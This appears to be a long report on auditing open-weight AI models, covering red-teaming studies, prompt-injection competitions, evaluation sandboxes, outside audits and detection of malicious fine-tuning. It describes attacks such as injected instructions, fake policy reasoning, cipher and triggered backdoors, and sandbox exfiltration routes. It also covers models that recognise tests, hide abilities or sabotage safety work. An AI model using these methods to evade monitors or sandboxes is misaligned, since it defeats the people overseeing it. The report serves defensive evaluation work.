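OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench took a lot of expert work for a fairly small test. Wallace and colleagues asked biologists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the biologist had to change several steps significantly. This made it unlikely that a model had seen the answers in training or could look them up.

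The experts wrote three questions for each procedure. They introduced a mistake into one step, described the experiment's result and asked what had gone wrong. They focused on physical details that people usually learn by practice, such as how to break up a tissue sample.

The experts submitted more than 100 procedures. After the experts had checked one another's work, the researchers kept 52 procedures, with a total of 156 questions. For a human baseline, 12 independent experts, all with a PhD in a relevant field and at least a year of laboratory experience, answered one question per procedure. The models answered the same 52 questions.

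OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. With only 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could move it. A score near 50% on 52 questions also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The questions are probably better than most public ones, but there are too few to measure small differences.

### People against automated attackers

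Two 2025 studies compared human and automated attacks on the same targets, and their results seem to conflict. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a calendar entry or a web page. It compared an automated search with more than 500 competition participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence.

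At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases. The search software succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per case. But this compares one run of the software with hundreds of people, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would do better. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software.

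Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that automated attacks did better than manual ones. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret, on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they used automation at some point, and 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

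These users chose their own methods, and those who could write attack software were probably already more skilled. The researchers also had to guess which sessions were automated, and they counted every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so their measure partly reflects persistence. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but people rarely write software for problems they can solve quickly by hand.

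Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated repetition, but their figures don't clearly support this. Users who mixed the two methods on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. Some who mixed methods may have turned to software only after failing by hand, which would make the mixed approach look worse than it is.

The recommendation is still sensible for an audit. The people in the first study collectively succeeded in every case, including those where the software failed, and software can easily repeat a successful idea hundreds of times. However, both studies measured success at getting past a defence, which is weak evidence of how well experts judge a dangerous answer.

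### Public competitions

An auditor can reach many more people through a competition than it could recruit itself. OpenAI launched one for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its open-weight models, on August 5, 2025, with a prize fund of $500,000, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Under the rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team had three weeks to submit up to five previously unreported flaws, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and elsewhere.

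The judges scored each flaw on severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and method. To get full marks for reproducibility, a team had to supply software that demonstrated the flaw automatically across several variations. An auditor could reasonably require the same of paid experts.

The number of entrants can be misleading. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a German research centre whose team did well, lists more than 5,900 participants but only about 600 ranked entries. Unless many participants worked in large teams, about nine in ten seem to have submitted nothing.

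Some of the work was valuable. Durner, who spoke about his own findings at the closing workshop, singled out a project that got past the model's rules by adding invented policy reasoning to the user's message. With access to the activations, the team could show that the model processed this text much like its own reasoning. The attack also worked on o4-mini, a closed model.

The competition could not replace an audit, though. OpenAI had published the weights on the day the competition began, so no finding could affect the decision to release them or repair the copies people had downloaded. The rules also excluded retraining the model or altering its weights, which are the main additional risks of an open-weight model. A developer that wants a competition to inform its decision has to hold it before release, on its own servers, and give some participants a version of the model that does not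 refuse requests.

Competitions that test several models at once have produced far more data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models by almost 2,000 people. Only about 3.4% of the attacks (over 62,000) succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. According to Gray Swan, which organised the competition, AISI helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed disputed results by hand.

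*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They held 271,588 conversations and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, so 3.2% of conversations and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Neither figure estimates how often an attacker would succeed, because beginners and experts both took part and people chose what to submit.

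Tools also affect who does well. In an earlier contest at the hacking conference DEF CON, competitors attacked OLMo, an open model protected by a separate filter. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* calls automated testing with AISI's Inspect software a huge advantage. A doctor or lawyer who cannot program may find a more serious problem and still lose such a contest.

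### Gaps, distress and dangerous findings

Experts are scarce, and they tend to test what they know. Suppose an audit covers six domains in five languages, and three experts have five days each. That leaves half a day for each of the 30 combinations, and there may be languages that none of the experts speaks. The auditor should publish the hours spent on each combination, so that readers don't assume a combination has no problems when it got little or no testing.

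The work can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators. Both have to look at distressing material, but red-teamers also have to help create it, often by playing a role in conversation with the model. Auditors should limit the hours spent on such material, let people decline a topic without losing pay, and offer them counselling. They also need spare experts, because people aren't really free to decline a topic if doing so would delay the audit.

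Some findings are too dangerous to publish. Before testing begins, the auditor should agree on who will decide what to publish. An expert who gets a convincing answer about a weapon should stop, because asking for more detail would only make the record more dangerous. The auditor should encrypt that record and show it to as few people as possible. Wallace and colleagues described only in general terms how they trained gpt-oss to be harmful, and they did not release the resulting weights.

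Secrecy makes the finding harder to check. A second team can repeat a sample of the secret cases under the same restrictions and publish only whether it got the same result. The auditor can also publish a hash of the full record, with random text added to the record so that nobody can guess its contents by trial and error. If a dispute arises, the auditor can show the record to a trusted third party, who can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

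## Third-party testing in a sandbox

The developer of the 30-billion-parameter model wants to publish it, so it has a reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favour. An outside evaluator has less at stake and may spot mistakes that the developer's staff have stopped noticing. But an outsider can report only on what the developer lets it see. The term "external audit" can mean anything from commenting on a draft to running the model independently for weeks.

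### Three services called an audit

In a method review, outsiders read the developer's test plan and results and suggest improvements, without running the model. In an access test, they run their own tests on a version of the model that the developer supplies. In a full audit, they choose the tests, inspect the developer's records and can report the result to the public or a regulator without asking permission. Company accounts receive a full audit, and the auditor's opinion appears with them even when it is unfavourable.

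| | Method review | Access test | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders get | Documents and meetings | The model, on agreed terms | The model, the records and the staff |
| What they can find | Weak tests, missing data, vague pass marks | Jailbreaks and abilities that the developer missed | All of these, and results that the developer left out |
| What they can't settle | Whether the reported results are correct | Whether the developer's other tests went badly | Whether someone will later invent a better attack |

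A method review is much more valuable if the reviewers can read the model's raw answers. Suppose the developer reports 29 harmful answers to the 400 requests in condition 1, which is just within the limit, but its judge model has missed another 20. If the reviewers rescore 60 randomly chosen answers from the 371 that were scored as safe, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the missed answers. This would take a few days and would not require running the model.

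### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the tester can measure | What the tester can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | How often jailbreaks work on the model and its filters | Abilities that refusals conceal |
| Version without refusals | What the model can do when it tries | How easily someone could remove the refusals, or what training would add |
| Fine-tuning rights | Whether refusals survive ordinary training, and how much harmful training adds | The effect of editing the weights or activations directly |
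| Weights in a controlled environment | All of the above, plus hashes, backdoor scans, abliteration and steering | Attacks that need more time or computing than the tester has |

Chat access covers only half of condition 1, because the tester can send the 400 requests to the original model but cannot make the fine-tuned versions. Conditions 2 and 3 require fine-tuning rights for at least a month. If the developer's service screens training data, the tester should ask the developer to turn the screening off, since people who download the weights can fine-tune without it.

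A tester who works through a service also cannot directly tell which weights produced the answers. As a partial check, the tester can record the service's next-token probabilities on a few hundred fixed prompts and later compare them with those from the published weights. Another round of training would usually change the probabilities noticeably, but an edit as small as Tanveer's backdoor would probably go undetected. Hashing the weight files on a machine that the tester controls is far more reliable.

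Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, but testers can't always read it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence of why GPT-5 acted as it did.

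Tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs also become less reliable if the model can recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes this argument about tests for deception, where the problem is most serious. Apollo runs such tests, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the argument also applies to tests of hacking ability. A model that recognised such a test could hide its ability, and the evaluator would need the weights to compare the model's activations with those of a clean model.

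A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep the weights from outsiders. That reason is weak for a developer that plans to publish its weights a few weeks after the tests. The developer still has to protect the weights during the tests, because nobody else should get a copy if the model fails.

### Building the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where testers can run a model without letting it reach outside systems. Testers especially need one for the 30-billion-parameter model, because they will train it to attack networks and then give it the tools to do so. In 2026, models under test at several laboratories reached real systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated, so the evaluator has to check that the isolation works.

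| Item | What the evaluator does | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Blocks all outgoing traffic, then permits only what a test needs | Try to reach an outside machine from inside the sandbox before every run |
| No live credentials | Uses invented passwords and keys | Search every disk for real ones, and turn off any keys that the cloud provider issues automatically |
| Custody of weights | Encrypts the files and lists everyone who can open them | Compare hashes on arrival, and require two people to approve any copy |
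| Complete logs | Sends each record immediately to a machine that the model can't alter | Perform a known action and find it in the log |
| Limits on tools | Gives each run only the tools, time and computing that its task needs | Request a forbidden tool from inside the sandbox |
| Stop rule | Lists in advance the events that end a run | Trigger one deliberately and time the shutdown |
| Person in charge | Names someone who can stop the tests without asking the developer | Call that person, and a deputy, at night |
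| Secure disposal | Deletes the weights, altered versions and backups, and destroys the encryption keys | Have a second person look for surviving copies and sign the record |

Blocking web traffic does not fully isolate a network. Computers find one another through the domain name system, or DNS, and a program can send data out inside the names it looks up. Data can also leave through a server that supplies software packages, if that server has its own internet connection. The evaluator should set up a machine outside the sandbox, try to contact it from inside by each of these routes, and check the outside machine's log for anything that arrived.

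Testers often run models' commands in containers, which start quickly but share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, which makes it the better choice for testing a model's ability to exploit such flaws. Each of the 60 attempts in condition 2 should run in its own virtual machine and share no files with the others, so that one attempt can't help another.

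Some tests need web pages, which conflicts with isolation. The evaluator can usually give the model saved copies of the pages it is likely to need. This also makes the test repeatable, but it may understate the model's ability if a useful page is missing. If live browsing is essential, as it may be in a biology test, the evaluator should run that test separately, without giving the model hacking tools.

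The weights take up 60 gigabytes, and a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them out in eight minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit per second would make this take five and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. But the limit gives little protection to a LoRA file, which is much smaller and may contain all the changes made by the harmful training. The altered versions need to be guarded more closely than the original, because the original will be public if it passes the audit.

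A stop rule is awkward to write when the test asks the model to attack something, because the rule can't halt the test at every attempted intrusion. It can halt the test when traffic is addressed to anything beyond the simulated network, when a planted password turns up where it doesn't belong, or when there is a gap in the logs. The software that enforces the rule should run outside the virtual machine, where the model can't turn it off.

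The plan also has to say how to count a stopped run. If the run was stopped because the model broke out of the sandbox, it should count as a successful attack under condition 2, where a single success fails the model. Discarding these runs would throw away the strongest evidence of danger. If a faulty log caused the stop, the evaluator can repeat the run.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments before the release of gpt-oss, and called the review's scope "intentionally narrow". Under OpenAI's guidelines, METR could recommend additional tests or ways to bring out dangerous abilities, if the recommendations concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR read an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a description of the training data, and transcripts of some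 tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed model, not gpt-oss. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

It made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Its own table shows how many OpenAI adopted:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
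| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine. METR does not explain the difference, but the extra one may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classed as only partially addressed.

The review improved the study in at least one important respect. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so METR thought the fourth, ProtocolQA, could largely decide whether a model counted as High, and asked for more checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test, consisting of laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.

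Four of the six additional tests METR suggested did not happen. A 14-business-day limit rules out much new work and is shorter than the month condition 3 gives a single skilled attacker. The developer of the 30-billion-parameter model should therefore get its method review before it registers the claim, while the reviewers can still change the tests without delaying the release.

METR had less success in getting OpenAI's criteria for calling a model High. It asked for clear criteria, and asked again after the paper appeared without them. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results. METR suggested that developers could share regular updates to their thresholds with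 the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them. A developer that wants to keep a threshold secret for a while could at least publish a hash of the document that states it before testing, and show reviewers the document afterwards.

METR was not asked to consider a well-resourced company, such as a biology start-up, that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. This case, which the threat model left out, matters for any model that users can fine-tune.

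METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions but made one material edit. It removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on thresholds, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Those differences would have helped readers judge what the review achieved.

### Inkling's outside testers

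Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling so that they could run their own tests. Thinking Machines assigned each of them a different area:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
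| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise tests |

This covered more ground than one team of generalists could have, but only one organisation tested each area, so there was no second result to compare with the first.

The findings were mild. According to the model card, Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, which Thinking Machines considers typical of open-weight models. The company also judged Inkling materially less capable than frontier models in the areas that would matter if a model escaped human control. It recommended that businesses add filters to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, which is good advice for a firm running a chatbot but doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights.

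The card combines the internal and external results without identifying which tester found what. The company itself concluded that Inkling adds no material risk. The use of four well-qualified testers makes that conclusion more believable, but readers can't tell whether FAR.AI, for example, would have put it as strongly.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights, which is irreversible, by opening access gradually. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a limited group using the model through a service, continues with monitored public access, and may end with open weights. Hosted fine-tuning, which the company can still monitor and withdraw, fits in before the last step. Security teams can use the early stages to fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

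Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial for open weights would typically not want to restrict the training data, because the goal is to see how people would misuse the published model. They add that malicious users would have little or no incentive to disguise their data. That may be true of curious or careless users. But someone planning a serious attack would do better to wait for the weights than to train the model where the developer is watching, so a trial that finds little misuse is weak evidence about determined attackers.

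Split deployment and homomorphic encryption are more technical ways to give partial access, but hosted fine-tuning is more realistic. In a split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that researchers don't yet know how much this would cost for a large model. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a model without decrypting it, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the example model.

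Thinking Machines has staged its releases. When it published Inkling in mid-July 2026, it was still testing the smaller Inkling-Small and promised to release the weights after testing. It released them on July 30 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026).

According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab made the model available on Tinker with closed weights on November 5, 2026. Customers could fine-tune it immediately but could not yet download the fine-tuned versions. The company planned to publish the full weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming had finished.

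This is the right order, and it leaves the company free to withdraw the model if the testers find something serious. The timetable is less convincing, because a company that has told its customers to expect the weights next week will find it harder to act on a bad result before then. A few days of monitored use also reveal little about rare misuse. Even if 3,000 customers used the model and none misused it, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, and a popular open-weight model may have millions of downloads. In July, the company had acknowledged that it still needed to work out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

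A staged release also fails if a bad result does not stop the next stage. AISI and CAISI published a critical assessment of Kimi K3's safeguards on July 23, 2026, while Moonshot still held the weights. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights anyway. The two institutes could warn the public but had no power to delay the release.

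### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a bad report. The developer can reduce this pressure by paying the whole fee before testing starts. Public funding removes the fee, but a government institute that depends on access the developer grants voluntarily still has to stay on good terms with the developer.

The choice of evaluator can matter even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a model is borderline, and any competent evaluator would have a 70% chance of failing it. If the developer hires four evaluators and publishes only a favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the model is 76%, assuming their results are independent. The developer of the 30-billion-parameter model should therefore name its evaluator in the registered plan and disclose every other outside test it commissions. It would be even better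 if someone else chose the evaluator, such as a university or a public body with a list of qualified evaluators.

Whoever controls the publication of test findings also controls when they are published. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and bypassed all of the model's real-time safeguards. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before launch, and FAR.AI planned to share more after a disclosure period. Such a delay makes sense for a hosted model because the provider can repair the fault before attackers learn of it. With an open-weight model, the finding has to reach whoever decides on the release before the weights are published.

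Someone also has to confirm that a repair works. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that red-teaming campaigns it had organised confirmed this. OpenAI may well be right, but it was vouching for its own repair. The contract should give the evaluator who found a fault the right to test the new version. Any repair to the 30-billion-parameter model's weights would produce a different model from the one in the registered claim, so the developer would have to repeat the other tests too.

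Even a published result may omit details readers need to judge it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with the 23 criteria in STREAM, a reporting standard. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight were met in full by at least one. Individual tests generally met far fewer. Since developers have already reported most of these details somewhere, an evaluator can reasonably ask for them in the contract.

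For the 30-billion-parameter model, the contract could let the evaluator publish a summary 30 days after testing ends, whatever the outcome. The developer would get ten of those days to correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker. It could not have a finding removed merely for being embarrassing. The report would state how many passages the evaluator had removed and why, and the developer could publish a reply.

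### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not exempt its developer from testing.

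Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of data. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and training it on 30 trillion would reach only about half the threshold. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time, on 45 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, slightly above the threshold, though this rule of thumb is too crude to settle the legal question.

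The Act allows a developer to do the testing itself, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception works only if the earlier model was safe enough.

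The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories also promise independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code lists publishing the weights as one way to provide this access, so it takes an open-weight developer almost no extra work, but it comes too late to affect the release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure instead of an audit. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must report how much they involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none can comply by reporting that. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers open weights.

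As introduced in 2025, AB 1405, another California bill, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. It would not itself require any developer to commission an audit. For Illinois SB 315, an open-weight developer's lawyer should first check the size threshold, then whether publishing weights counts as deployment and whether an evaluator that the developer pays qualifies as independent.

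## Auditing the versions that users make

Suppose a software company downloads the 30-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on its own customer-support conversations. The result is an untested child of the audited model. Some of the parent's results are still useful. Conditions 2 to 4 of the developer's claim estimate how dangerous a deliberately altered version could be, and a backdoor in the parent may well survive in the child. But condition 1 covers only the versions that the testers made. The company's training may have accidentally weakened the model's refusals, and a malicious trainer could add a trigger that the parent lacked.

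Someone therefore has to test the fine-tuned model itself. Who can do so depends on where it was fine-tuned and how people access it.

| | Provider of hosted fine-tuning | Business that deploys the child | Site that distributes the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can inspect | The training data, the parent and the child | The child, along with the company's own data, instructions, filters and tools | The uploaded files and their description |
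| What it can't see | Much of the product that the customer builds around the model | The weights, if the model is hosted | Unpublished training data, and what people do after downloading |
| What it can do about a bad result | Withhold or withdraw the child | Go back to the parent or an earlier version | Label or remove its own copy |

### Checking a hosted fine-tuning job

The provider has the training data and both models, so it can do the most thorough audit. It starts by screening the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of content that stop a job: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing for the failed job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives an attacker a hint about what to change and lets them try again for free.

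Screening training data takes few resources and stops careless attackers. But a filter usually checks each example separately, so it can miss a set of individually harmless examples that together teach a model to obey any instruction. An attacker can also write harmful examples in a code that the filter can't decode, or hide a few among many ordinary ones.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a dataset in which 1% of the examples were malicious. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the malicious examples but did flag some innocent ones, including a passage musing about death. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each example by how much it would degrade the model's safety instead of by its content. This could also help with harmless data that accidentally weakens refusals, since it contains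 nothing for a content filter to flag.

After training, the provider tests the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it looks for in the training data. Neither company has a separate category for hacking or biological weapons, although OpenAI's category for advice on illicit acts could cover both. Neither guide states the pass thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", so nobody can later check how close a model came to failing.

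Customers can't always tell why a verdict has changed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests after training on a dataset that had passed before, with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This is only one complaint. A provider could avoid such confusion by running every new version of its tests on a few fixed models before using it.

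Testing with ordinary harmful requests also fails to detect a model that complies only when a request contains a trigger or uses a secret code. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps auditors detect this behavior. In one of Egler and colleagues' audits, the original model replied that an encoded request looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. An ordinary customer would have little reason to train a model to do that.

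The provider can also compare the two models statistically. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for poisoned tasks using only the five most likely tokens at each position in the two models' answers, so it doesn't need the weights or the training data. However, it assumes the poisoned task is on a list the auditor drew up in advance.

The provider then decides whether to release the fine-tuned version, reject it or have a person review it. For some closed models, only one company may be left to make these decisions. Microsoft said that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

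### An AI agent as the auditor

Egler and colleagues gave the whole investigation to an AI agent, a language model that chooses and uses tools over many steps. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, get summaries of the full dataset, query the original and fine-tuned models, write and run code, and run a set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the data, for example by adding a suspected trigger. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

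The researchers used eight attacks from earlier studies, all carried out on GPT models through OpenAI's own service. All eight had got past the existing defences. Two trained the model to stop refusing when given a particular instruction, and two taught it to exchange harmful messages in code. Another two used insecure programming code, one of them with a trigger. The seventh used the dataset with 1% malicious examples. The last used only sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned model, which can pass on some of that model's behaviour.

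For comparison, five models were fine-tuned on harmless data: two general sets of instructions and answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
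|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, then a final audit | 49.4% | 50.7% |

When the agent had the training data and could query both models, letting it also adapt the harmful requests raised its detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 45.3%. Repeating the simpler audit ten times before a final one raised the rate slightly further, to 49.4%. The standard requests alone detected almost nothing without false alarms, so a provider that runs only a fixed test on every finished model would miss many attacks that the training data could help it find.

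The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain. With all the tools, the 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, which scored 9 out of 10. Raising the cut-off to 10 removes that false alarm but reduces detection to 6.2%. One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five models. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same audits, so it still needs to be tested on new fine-tuning jobs.

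The attacks were also well known. The agent gave some of its highest scores to the backdoored model, and Egler and colleagues suggest that the agent's own training data probably described such backdoors. The agent had the most trouble with the number sequences. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they warn that an attacker could plant text in the training data telling the agent that the job is harmless.

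Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The provider may want to block such a model even if the customer meant no harm, but it should help the customer fix the model rather than close their account.

An audit using only the training data and questions to both models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. The 56.2% result required more tools and longer audits, so the $1 price doesn't apply to it.

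### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs and 1% of them are malicious. The agent flags about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 99. Only about 36% of the 155 flags are right, even though the agent is wrong about just one harmless job in a hundred. If π is the malicious share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

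Share of flags that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The result depends heavily on π, which no provider knows exactly.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Detection and false-alarm rates | Malicious jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.2% and 1% | 281 | 95 | 75% |
| 100 | 56.2% and 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 100 | 60.1% and 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 56.2% and 1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |

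The third row uses the agent's results at a more lenient cut-off. The provider catches four more attackers than in the second row, but also flags nearly 400 more honest customers.

If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away almost two honest customers for each attacker, so a person should review the flags. At two hours each, 155 reviews would take about eight working weeks, which is manageable for a company with 10,000 jobs. The reviewer should start from the agent's evidence, such as a harmful answer and the request that produced it, and try to reproduce it. Searching without that evidence would take far longer. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes exercises in which teams searched a model for hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of hours.

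If the reviewers judge 90% of the flagged jobs correctly, the provider blocks about 51 malicious jobs and 10 harmless ones. But the reviewers never see the 44 malicious jobs that the agent missed. The provider should also send them a random sample of unflagged jobs, though they would need to read more than 200 on average to find one malicious job.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each job has an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who submits three jobs from different accounts has an 82% chance of getting at least one through. The provider therefore has to monitor how customers use a model after releasing it, and check whether rejected customers return under other names.

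### Later detectors

A better detector must detect more and raise fewer false alarms. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained it on several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour to report. They then added it to nine new models that answered harmful requests in code. The adapter identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once in seven of the nine models.

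That figure is slightly higher than 56.2%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a success if any of five guesses was right and did not fix a false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that the adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. In a related test, 33% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed contained a report of underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that did not. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need the training data. A provider has to build an adapter for each parent, but checking another child then takes little work.

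Detectors that read a model's activations may raise fewer false alarms. *CANARY* (2026) reports an internal signal that appeared after training on harmful medical advice but not after training on a harmless change of persona or on random text. These two kinds of harmless training are a small sample of what customers do. Testing the models' answers revealed the harmful training only when at least 7.5% of the data was harmful.

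Coded messages have received the most attention. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that simple probes of the model's activations predicted harm well, even for codes they were not trained on. The paper did not test attackers who try to evade the probes. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another method, which recovered harmful instructions from coded training data by searching for text that has a similar effect on the model.

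The studies used different models, attacks and measures, so their results don't show that any newer system beats the auditing agent. Egler and colleagues expect their agent to improve with access to activations, so a provider could reasonably use the new methods as extra tools and measure the false alarms on its own past fine-tuning jobs.

### A regression audit for the business

When programmers change a program, they rerun its old tests to check that nothing has broken, which they call regression testing. A business that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can do the same for safety:

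1. Record the hashes of the parent and child, and save the training data and settings.
2. Choose the tests before training. The software company could use 400 harmful requests, including some about its own products, 100 benign look-alikes and a set of ordinary support questions. Some of the tests should be whole conversations.
3. Run the tests on the parent and the child with the same instructions, filters, tools and judge model. Then repeat the harmful requests without the filters, which can hide a decline.
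4. Compare the results with limits set in advance, and keep the previous version ready in case the child fails.

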